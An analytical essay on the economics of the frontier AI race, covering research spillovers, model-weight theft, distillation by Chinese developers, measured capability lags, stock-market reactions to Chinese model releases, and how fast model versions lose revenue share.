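| 1 | 8.7 | 21.1 | 100.0 |

The first two columns of amounts cross over, as race spending and joint spending do in the contest. With no spillovers, rivals do more than twice the research that would be best for them jointly. They are overspending only in that sense, because the last column shows that they still do less than would be best once customers are counted. In correcting an error in the original paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) confirmed that when spillovers are small, full rivalry comes closer to this social optimum than either form of cooperation they studied. But their model leaves out accidents and wars, which are usually what worry people who want a slower AI race.

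Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, uses a single number to account for research benefits that companies don't capture. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest in chips and in research on hardware and software. A planner who counted every benefit would do more research than companies would, so Epoch AI added an optional "R&D wedge," ξ. With the wedge on, the planner treats research spending of I as if only I/ξ were effective.

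In *GATE*, efficiency grows in proportion to research spending raised to a power λ, so the wedge divides the perceived return on each extra dollar by ξ to the power λ. If λ is 0.5 and ξ is 4, that return is half what it was. With everything else held fixed, the planner would cut research to a quarter. (Epoch AI's printed formula for the marginal return leaves out a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, it would make research look more valuable when returns are diminishing, the opposite of what the text describes.)

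The wedge in *GATE*, ξ, applies to research but not to chip purchases. It captures only one of the two opposing forces, because the model's planner has no rivals to take customers from. Users can set ξ below 1 to represent overinvestment, but *GATE* provides no way to estimate how far below 1 a race would push it.

### Copying takes research of its own

The discussion so far has assumed that copying is free. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to be able to understand and use other people's discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. If there is more to learn from rivals, a firm may therefore do more research of its own, so spillovers can raise an industry's total research spending.

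*Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) models firms whose research lowers their costs directly and also lets them use more of their rivals' research. When absorbing knowledge takes effort, a firm's own research becomes more valuable and it benefits less from its rival's. The added value of its own research disappears if copying is effortless, because the firm can then absorb its rival's work without doing research, and also if copying is impossible, because no amount of research would help it absorb that work.

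One example uses a formula from Kamien and Zang, in which a firm can use (1 − δ)·x^δ·X^(1−δ) of its rival's research, where x is its own research, X is the rival's, and δ measures how hard the rival's research is to absorb, from 0 to 1. The two firms are equal, and each would benefit as much from the other's research as from its own if absorbing it were effortless. At δ = 0.5, an extra unit of a firm's own research is worth 25% more than its direct effect, because it also helps the firm absorb its rival's work. An extra unit of the rival's research is worth only a fifth as much to the firm as a unit of its own. Even at δ = 0.2, it is worth only about 0.55 times as much.

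Running a stolen model takes engineers and hardware but little research, so δ is close to 0 for weights and their theft mostly discourages spending. Training methods are harder to absorb, because a developer that learns of a rival's new method still needs experienced researchers to make it work with its own data and chips. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, notes that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to build the next one. A follower that wants to keep up by copying methods therefore has to keep paying for experiments.

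The evidence that absorptive capacity exists is fairly good. Leahy and Neary cite studies of industries in 13 OECD countries, of individual firms and of pharmaceutical research. The evidence on whether spillovers raise or lower total research is more mixed. Ceccagnoli (2005) suggests that spillovers may stimulate a firm's research in industries where some rivals are much better innovators than others. Frontier AI fits that description reasonably well, but none of these studies covers an industry in which a competitor can copy the finished product as a file.

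### Spending after a theft

People who work on AI security tend to expect theft to make the race worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the race. This warning and Jordan's argument are mostly about different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. Jordan describes developers who expect a theft and haven't yet spent the money. After a theft, the money has already been spent and the rivals are closer together, which leads them to spend more.

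The race for two smaller prizes can show both effects. The head start that came with the first prize led each developer to spend 32 in the first round and only 12.8 in the second. Suppose the loser unexpectedly steals the winner's model between the rounds and uses it for research. The second round becomes an even contest, so each developer spends 20 on it, and each developer's total spending rises from 44.8 to 52.

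If both had expected the theft, they would have known that winning the first round would give no head start. Each would then have spent 20 in the first round as well as 20 in the second, for a total of 40. If they had also expected the thief to take an equal share of the first-round prize, each would have spent nothing in the first round and 20 in the second.

This kind of theft would be most valuable when the developer hasn't released the model. Banerjee imagines an internal model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, even if it never sold the model.

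A developer whose model has been stolen has another reason to train a better one quickly. Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already has. Suppose a leading developer earns a profit of 60 from its current model and could earn 100 from a better one, so the better model adds only 40. If a thief's copy destroys the profits on the current model, the better one adds the full 100. The leader then has two and a half times as much to gain from its next training run, provided it can prevent the next model from being stolen.

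Whether theft raises or lowers spending depends largely on whether developers expect the next model to be secure. In the version of the contest where somebody always wins, two developers spend 25.6 each when one has a fourfold advantage and the stake is 160. A theft that makes them equal raises this to 40 each if they think the next model will be secure. If they expect a thief to copy the next model with probability s, each spends 40(1 − s). Assuming they had not worried about theft before, spending therefore rises only if s is below 0.36. A theft would speed up the race if it led a developer to fix its security, but slow it down if it convinced everybody that nothing can stay secret.

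Stealing weights would also not make the two sides equal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI agreements between a leader and a follower. The follower advances by absorbing what the leader has done and by doing its own research, but the absorption stops if it overtakes the leader, so it can stay ahead only through research. Chinese developers have a much smaller supply of chips, so they could steal a frontier model and still run far fewer experiments with it than its American owner. The less the stolen model contributes relative to that hardware gap, the less the theft would bring the two sides closer.

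## How models and methods reach rivals, and how quickly

The contest treats copying as a single event with probability s. In practice, a rival might obtain a finished model, the knowledge needed to build one, or only a large sample of a model's answers. These cases differ a lot in what the rival can then do and in the quality of the public evidence.

### Stolen weights

RAND (2024) studied how to protect model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. To get a model's full capabilities, a thief who has its weights needs only its architecture and hardware to run it on. It might be possible to work out the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, a thief could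 generate a trillion tokens for less than $5 million, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

RAND considers weights easier to protect than the knowledge used to create them. A model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers, and most employees can do their jobs without being able to read the whole file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it. The main difficulty in protecting weights is that a company selling access to a model has to keep it online, which limits how far the company can isolate the machines that hold the file.

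RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest. Level 3 should stop organized criminals and company insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop them even when the theft is one of their top priorities. RAND concluded that sufficient security would take far more investment than developers seemed on course to make.

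Situational Awareness, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024, recommends RAND's study and lists what protection against states might require. Data centers, including those that serve users, would have no connection to outside networks. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for handling secrets, and nobody could run code without a second person's approval. One security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash security program by private companies, China could probably steal an AGI's weights if it made the theft its first priority. The expert said that only something like a government project would bring the probability below 10%.

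At the time, Google DeepMind rated itself at level 0 on a separate security scale, where level 3 would be enough to stop North Korea and level 4 would give some chance of stopping the most capable states. Outsiders have little evidence of how much the leading developers' security has changed since.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases, someone the developer had given the weights to passed them on, so neither leak is much evidence about espionage. The lack of any confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim might not notice a competent theft and might not announce one it did notice.

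### Methods and the people who know them

Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets mattered more than model weights in 2024, because a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, while a good training method would improve every later model. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. He estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result roughly 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a country whose methods are two years behind needs 10 times as much compute to keep up, and one four years behind needs 100 times as much. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised China's compute costs perhaps threefold.

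He also predicted that without better security, American developers would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. One of the breakthroughs he had in mind was reinforcement learning, and here knowledge did spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models, by the count in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

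Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole the method, although American officials suspected it of distilling OpenAI's models. This makes the prediction hard to score, because the gap would be short whether Chinese developers had stolen the secrets or worked them out themselves once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

The size of the advantage is easier to check. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. It may have taken 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. If it is right, Moonshot got close to GPT-5's score with about a tenth of the compute. At Aschenbrenner's rate, six months of progress would reduce the compute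 needed by less than half.

A developer whose methods were years out of date could not have done this. Either the secrets had leaked by then, or they were worth far less than a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, at least on these benchmarks. The comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency if it trained on another model's answers, because its FLOP count leaves out the compute used for the other model. American developers may also have pulled ahead since. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that it has found ways to train with much less compute, and it isn't publishing them.

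Employees who change companies also take methods with them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, noted that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought improvements in efficiency were by then spreading mainly through such moves. This is an observation in a footnote, not a measurement, but it is plausible. A researcher who moves can tell a new employer which experiments failed, though the employer still needs the chips and data to use the advice.

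So far, pay seems to draw researchers toward American companies, although Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese developer could offer $100 million to someone with all the secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Its author guesses that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If so, job changes probably erode American companies' leads over each other more than they erode the American lead over China.

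### Distillation

Distillation now usually means training a model on a stronger model's written answers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The term originally meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible answer. A developer can collect the stronger model's written answers as a paying customer, but it also needs a reasonably capable model to start from, chips to train it on, and good questions to ask.

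In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models, but objected to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

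Anthropic made a further accusation in June, this time against operators it linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts across both disclosures. Alibaba accounts for 28.8 million of the exchanges, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

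The Alibaba campaign lasted from April 22 to June 5 and involved almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Many of the exchanges passed through resellers, which offer access to American models in places where the developers don't. Just Security reports that one reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. SCSP acknowledges that a customer who uses a reseller isn't necessarily distilling anything.

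Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on the American companies by reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

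The documents show that distillation is common and fairly open in China. The government encourages it as a way to get AI into factories, but does not tell companies to distill American models. The documents are less informative about the leading Chinese models, because the projects Reuters describes mostly trained smaller ones, some with only a few thousand examples. A paper from February 2026 still used GPT-4o, then almost two years old.

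### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives a technical reason to side with the developers. Other models' answers now mostly give a new model a starting point. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The attempts should be the model's own, because other models' answers don't teach it to recover from its own mistakes. Beren therefore expects that losing access to Western models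 would do little harm to this stage of training in China.

The two stages may not be so separate. Many tasks have no program that can check the result, but a strong model can grade the attempts instead. DeepSeek used Claude in roughly this way, according to Just Security's summary of Anthropic's findings. Each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could therefore have been more useful than each of MiniMax's 13 million. The same article, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

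If imitation works less well for long tasks, models that rely on it should be further behind on those tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this pattern. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks. On long, multi-step simulated attacks, it matched only a model from almost seven months earlier. But a developer that never distilled another model might show the same pattern if it had too few chips for reinforcement learning. AISI also considers its evidence on long attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests.

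Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has prompted a similar argument. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could exploit 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's AI testing center.) Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the results as support for the distillation allegations. The argument has some logic, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, and a distiller can't collect answers that a model won't give. However, Moonshot may have put less effort into training Kimi K3 to hack than into the tasks that sell its models.

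Chinese developers also have other sources of training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent companies such as Moonshot, because large ones like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to be teachers. They may be better teachers for some purposes, because a developer with the weights can see the probabilities behind every word and can have the teacher rate the student's own attempts, which avoids Beren's objection to borrowed answers.

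American developers borrow from Chinese companies too. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, included OpenThoughts 3, a collection of worked solutions generated with a model from Alibaba. An American developer can also download a Chinese model and train it further, so some of what Chinese companies spend on training reduces costs in the United States.

### Open release

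When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, but running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Most users will instead pay a company to run the model, and competition between such companies tends to keep the price low.

In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on narrow tasks that both solved every time.

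Open releases affect American developers differently from theft. A rival's free model of similar quality can lose Anthropic business by limiting what it can charge for Claude, even if nobody has copied Claude. In the contest's terms, an open release lowers c, the value that a model keeps once somebody else has an equivalent. It has little effect on what a developer can charge for a model that is clearly better than anything available for download, so the value of a training run depends largely on how long its model stays better.

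### Measured lags

The usual measure is the calendar lag, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. How long the leader could stop and still be ahead is a different quantity, and it matters more for an agreed slowdown. For each major open-weight model, Raschka takes the day its weights became public and counts back to the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

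| Source | Comparison with leading closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, general index | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo at release, general index | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026, ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023, ECI | 7 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
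| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |

The estimates vary partly because they track different followers. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers only Chinese models since 2023, a period in which the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Its four-month average covers open-weight models from any country since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for open-weight models was three months, so the gap hasn't been closing steadily. The gap also widens and narrows in SCSP's chart, where the Chinese frontier was about 3 ECI points behind in January 2025 and about 9 behind that November.

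These estimates are less precise than a count in days suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The lag would be more than eight months at the bottom of that range and zero at the top. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the models in the same way, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the interval implies.

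The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference to the estimated gap. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On a private test of porting software between programming languages, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

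To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, weighting five fields equally, and converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. A single score can't show that a model is nearly level in mathematics but far behind in hacking. The eight-month lag is an average across fields, and a different weighting would give a different lag.

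Estimates of Kimi K3's gap with the US frontier differ widely by method. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It also beat both in front-end coding tests (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited an American Enterprise Institute report arguing that China had caught up. Raschka counted 95 days. A week after the model's release, the British and American testers reported that it had failed to take control in any of the 41 browser tasks. It completed a long simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

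Raschka's 95 days seems the most reasonable general estimate of these, but the hacking results are a better guide for governments worried about cyberattacks. All of the comparisons use public models, though, and developers often have better ones in-house. If Anthropic had a model internally for months before releasing it, the comparisons understate its lead over followers by those months.

### Falling costs and the leader's head start

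Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied anything. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer that invests i dollars in training gets performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a is the performance that those operations produce. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also give developers with large budgets more performance for their money, so the largest investors keep discovering new capabilities first and other developers reach them later.

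A follower's delay depends on its budget relative to the leader's. Suppose the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of G each year, and the follower has 1/R of the leader's budget. If both budgets stay constant, the follower needs ln R / ln G years to match the leader's current performance. Multiplying Aschenbrenner's estimate for algorithms (3.2) by Epoch AI's for chips (1.49) gives a G of about 4.7. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be about 18 months behind.

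If the leader's and follower's budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training costs have, the lag falls to about 10 months, because the leader had much less to spend 10 months ago. If only the leader's budget grows, the follower keeps falling further behind.

OpenAI's $5 billion R&D computing budget was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, although the figures cover slightly different periods. On these assumptions, the two Chinese companies should be 13 to 15 months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best Chinese models at seven months, the lag the formula gives for a follower with about a fifth of the leader's budget.

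Leaked methods alone can't explain the difference, because the formula already assumes that everybody has the same algorithms. Distillation might explain part of it, and so might followers skipping experiments once a leader has shown what works, which makes a small research budget go further. The comparison may also be misleading, since Alibaba and other large Chinese companies can spend more than Z.ai, and benchmarks can overstate how good a follower's model is. The calculation is too rough to show how much each of these contributes, but it suggests that followers benefit substantially from research they haven't paid for.

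Pilz and colleagues also consider when being first is an advantage. If better performance eventually stops being useful, as with programs that read handwritten digits, the leader gains nothing by improving further and the others catch up. Where customers only want the best, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can be very valuable. The developer of the first model to cross some threshold of usefulness may have the market to itself until costs fall far enough for others to follow.

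Raschka's dates give one example of how long a model can go without a downloadable equivalent. Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 323 in early June 2026. Kimi K3 didn't match it, and unless another open-weight model did so sooner, nobody could download an equivalent until Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 148 days later. The 64-day lag at that release is for a higher score, which Anthropic didn't reach until September.

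## Why spending kept growing although models are copied

Copying reduces what a training run earns, but the run can still pay if enough of the money comes in early. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the model earns $200 million a month, after the cost of serving customers, until somebody else has an equivalent. After 12 months it is obsolete in any case. (These numbers are all invented.) If the copy ends the owner's earnings completely, the lead must last five months for the owner to get its money back. If the owner still earns $50 million a month after the copy appears, a lead of T months brings in

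200T + 50(12 − T)

million dollars, which reaches 1,000 when T is about 2.7. An owner that could still earn a little over $83 million a month would need no lead at all.

Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about four months on average in 2026. That lead is too short to justify the investment if a developer loses all its earnings once its model is copied, but more than long enough if it keeps a quarter of them. The answer to Peter Jordan's puzzle of why investors pay for models that others can copy therefore depends heavily on how much a developer can still earn after an equivalent model exists.

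### How markets reacted to two Chinese models

If investors thought that copying made training runs worthless, a strong new Chinese model would lower the share prices of companies that pay for them. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared two releases in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly a few days later, after outside analyses had circulated. Prices reacted almost immediately to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026. The table shows price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last.

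| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| Anthropic, pre-IPO futures | None | −1.8% |
| OpenAI, pre-IPO futures | None | −5.0% |

The broad market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies took the biggest losses. Taboga reads the first episode as news about how much computing a frontier model needs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and it reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train R1's base model. That figure left out earlier research, and later analysts doubted DeepSeek's efficiency claims. Chipmakers fell most because, if the figure was even roughly right, forecasts of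 chip sales were too high.

Kimi K3 was not especially cheap. A standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced text at about half the speed. Taboga thinks investors learned that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price, which was worst for companies selling similar models. Z.ai had the best open-weight model before Kimi K3, and MiniMax had a similar niche. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have large businesses besides AI, and none of their share prices fell more than 1.3%.

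None of this shows what either release caused. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider repricing of chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects, and notes that other news may have hidden part of a reaction or exaggerated it. The futures on Anthropic and OpenAI traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, perhaps with few buyers and sellers. Share prices also respond only to surprises. Investors who already expected a Chinese equivalent within months had no reason to sell when it arrived, so small losses could mean either that investors thought copying does little harm or that prices already reflected the harm they expected.

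The fear behind the first sell-off has so far proved wrong. Taboga notes that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to most developers' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share from the four largest American sellers' closed models fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models grew almost 40-fold.

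### What a copy leaves behind

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, of which the model's weights are only one part. Publishing or stealing the weights does not transfer the other parts, which economists call complementary assets. For an AI developer, these include an established user base, the software that connects a model to tools and information, the hardware to serve all its users, contracts that customers trust, and data on how people use the product.

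A company that copies a model still needs computing power to serve it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. A company that stole Claude's weights would face the same problem.

Switching costs look less reliable. A business that has built a coding agent into its work must redo permissions, connections and tests to change supplier. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from mid-2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although they cost around six times as much as open models and were only slightly better. By July 2026, the leading American developers' closed models had the 23% share already mentioned. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a change this large suggests that many of OpenRouter's customers can switch if the savings are big enough. One startup, Lindy,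 reportedly switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Banks, hospitals and governments are more likely to trust American developers. These customers want a supplier they can hold liable, and they may worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Part of this advantage disappears when a Chinese model's weights are public, since an American cloud company can run the model on its own machines and sign the contract itself. The value of usage data depends on how much a rival can recover through distillation, and that amount is still unsettled.

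In the contest model, complementary assets such as customers and data centers raise c, the value that a model keeps for its owner after a rival gets it. They may also leave the copier with less than the developer it copied, which preserves some incentive to win. But a company benefits from these assets whether or not it trained the best model. A company with both customers and data centers could put somebody else's open-weight model into its products and save the cost of the training run. Complementary assets therefore better explain why developers still earn revenue after their models are copied than why they pay to be first.

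### How fast a model loses its customers

Being first matters more if customers leave quickly for something better. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly customers leave. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its web pages, and matched the sales with independent benchmark scores. A model's weights don't wear out, so if an unchanged version loses revenue share, the main reason must be that customers have better alternatives.

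The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and 96% within a year, counting from its fourth week on sale. List prices rarely changed, so customers were switching to other models rather than paying less for the same one.

To work out who gained, Zhang and colleagues used versions more than 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a baseline, assuming that customers' opinion of them no longer changed. With this baseline, rivals' newer versions account for 84% of the average first-year decline and the developer's own newer versions for 14%. If customers prefer to stay with a developer they already use, its own newer versions may account for about a third. When the baseline is versions at least a year old, the part attributed to rivals falls to 53%. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but rivals are the largest cause with either baseline.

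The speed follows from a standard model of how customers choose. If two versions have the same price and differ only in capability k, their market shares are in proportion to e^(θk). When every alternative improves at rate g and one version stays as it is, that version's share s falls at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

The estimate of θ is 2.74, so a version one standard deviation more capable than another gets about 15 times as much use. The frontier rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had 1.6% of the market. The formula therefore predicts that such a version would lose 94% of its share in the first year. The measured loss to other products was 92%.

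How quickly customers left a version depended on what they used it for. A frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, but its share in translation didn't measurably decline. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies with negotiated contracts are missing from the data and probably leave more slowly. ChatGPT's users may leave an old version even faster, because developers usually change the default model in their own apps.

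A model version can lose market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about 12-fold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had near the start. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly, and in a market growing at their pace, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

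These figures help answer Jordan's question because they show how little of a model's revenue may be left to earn when a copy arrives. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model's share of revenue falls by about 7% a week on average. At that rate, a model in a market that isn't growing would still have 30% of its lifetime revenue to come after four months and 12% after seven. If the market grew about as fast as the big developers' revenue, the figures would be roughly 45% and 25%. By then, better models would already have taken most of the revenue that a copy could otherwise have taken.

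This calculation leaves out any effect of copying on rivals' progress, which makes the leader's position look better than it is. Some of the newer models that took the leader's customers may have improved by distilling its model or using its methods. In the formula, if copying doubled the pace of rivals' improvement, a model would lose its share twice as fast.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much revenue a version needs to repay its development cost. With a 60% profit margin and a market growing at the developers' pace, its annualized revenue must reach 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within about a month of launch. The invented model passes this test because earning $200 million a month at a 60% margin means $4 billion a year in revenue, four times its $1 billion cost. If its revenue then declined like the median version's, it would earn $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion over its life. If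 the market stopped growing, it would earn about $960 million, slightly less than it cost.

When a version becomes obsolete, its developer can still use the data, methods and experience in the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimated the value of what carries over from 47 cases in which a release moved a developer sharply forward relative to the five leaders. The average gain shrank from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Their preferred estimates put the loss at 39% to 50% a year, compared with 96% for a single version. The uncertainty interval is wide, from about 16% to 76%, but even its upper end is well below 96%. Algorithmic secrets therefore look like a more durable investment than weights, provided that they stay secret.

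### Too little investment or too much

When a developer improves its model, some of its new revenue comes from customers it takes from rivals. Economists call this business stealing. It encourages too much investment, because the developer gains revenue that is only a transfer from its rivals and adds no value to society. But the developer also can't charge customers for the full value of the improvement, which encourages too little investment.

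Zhang and colleagues found that the second is larger. If developers set prices to maximize their profits and don't change their investment in response to each other, the ratio of business stealing to uncaptured customer benefit is

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

Here s is one developer's share of the market, and s₀ is the share of the "outside option", which consists of free services and models that the economists couldn't match to benchmark data. Their model treats this option as an open-weight alternative sold at cost. With s = 0.27 and s₀ = 0.19, the ratio is 0.74. It is below one because some new customers come from the outside option, where no rival loses profit. A planner who counted everybody's gains would value a small improvement 17% more than the developer does.

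The weakest part of this estimate is how customers respond to prices, because prices changed too rarely to measure the response well. The main estimate of that response is hard to believe because it implies that developers could increase their profits by charging more. For plausible profit margins, the main estimate and the alternatives give ratios from 0.15 to 0.89, all of which still imply too little investment. A more serious limitation for anyone worried about an AI race is that the planner counts only profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing. Like the older models of research spillovers, this leaves out accidents and wars.

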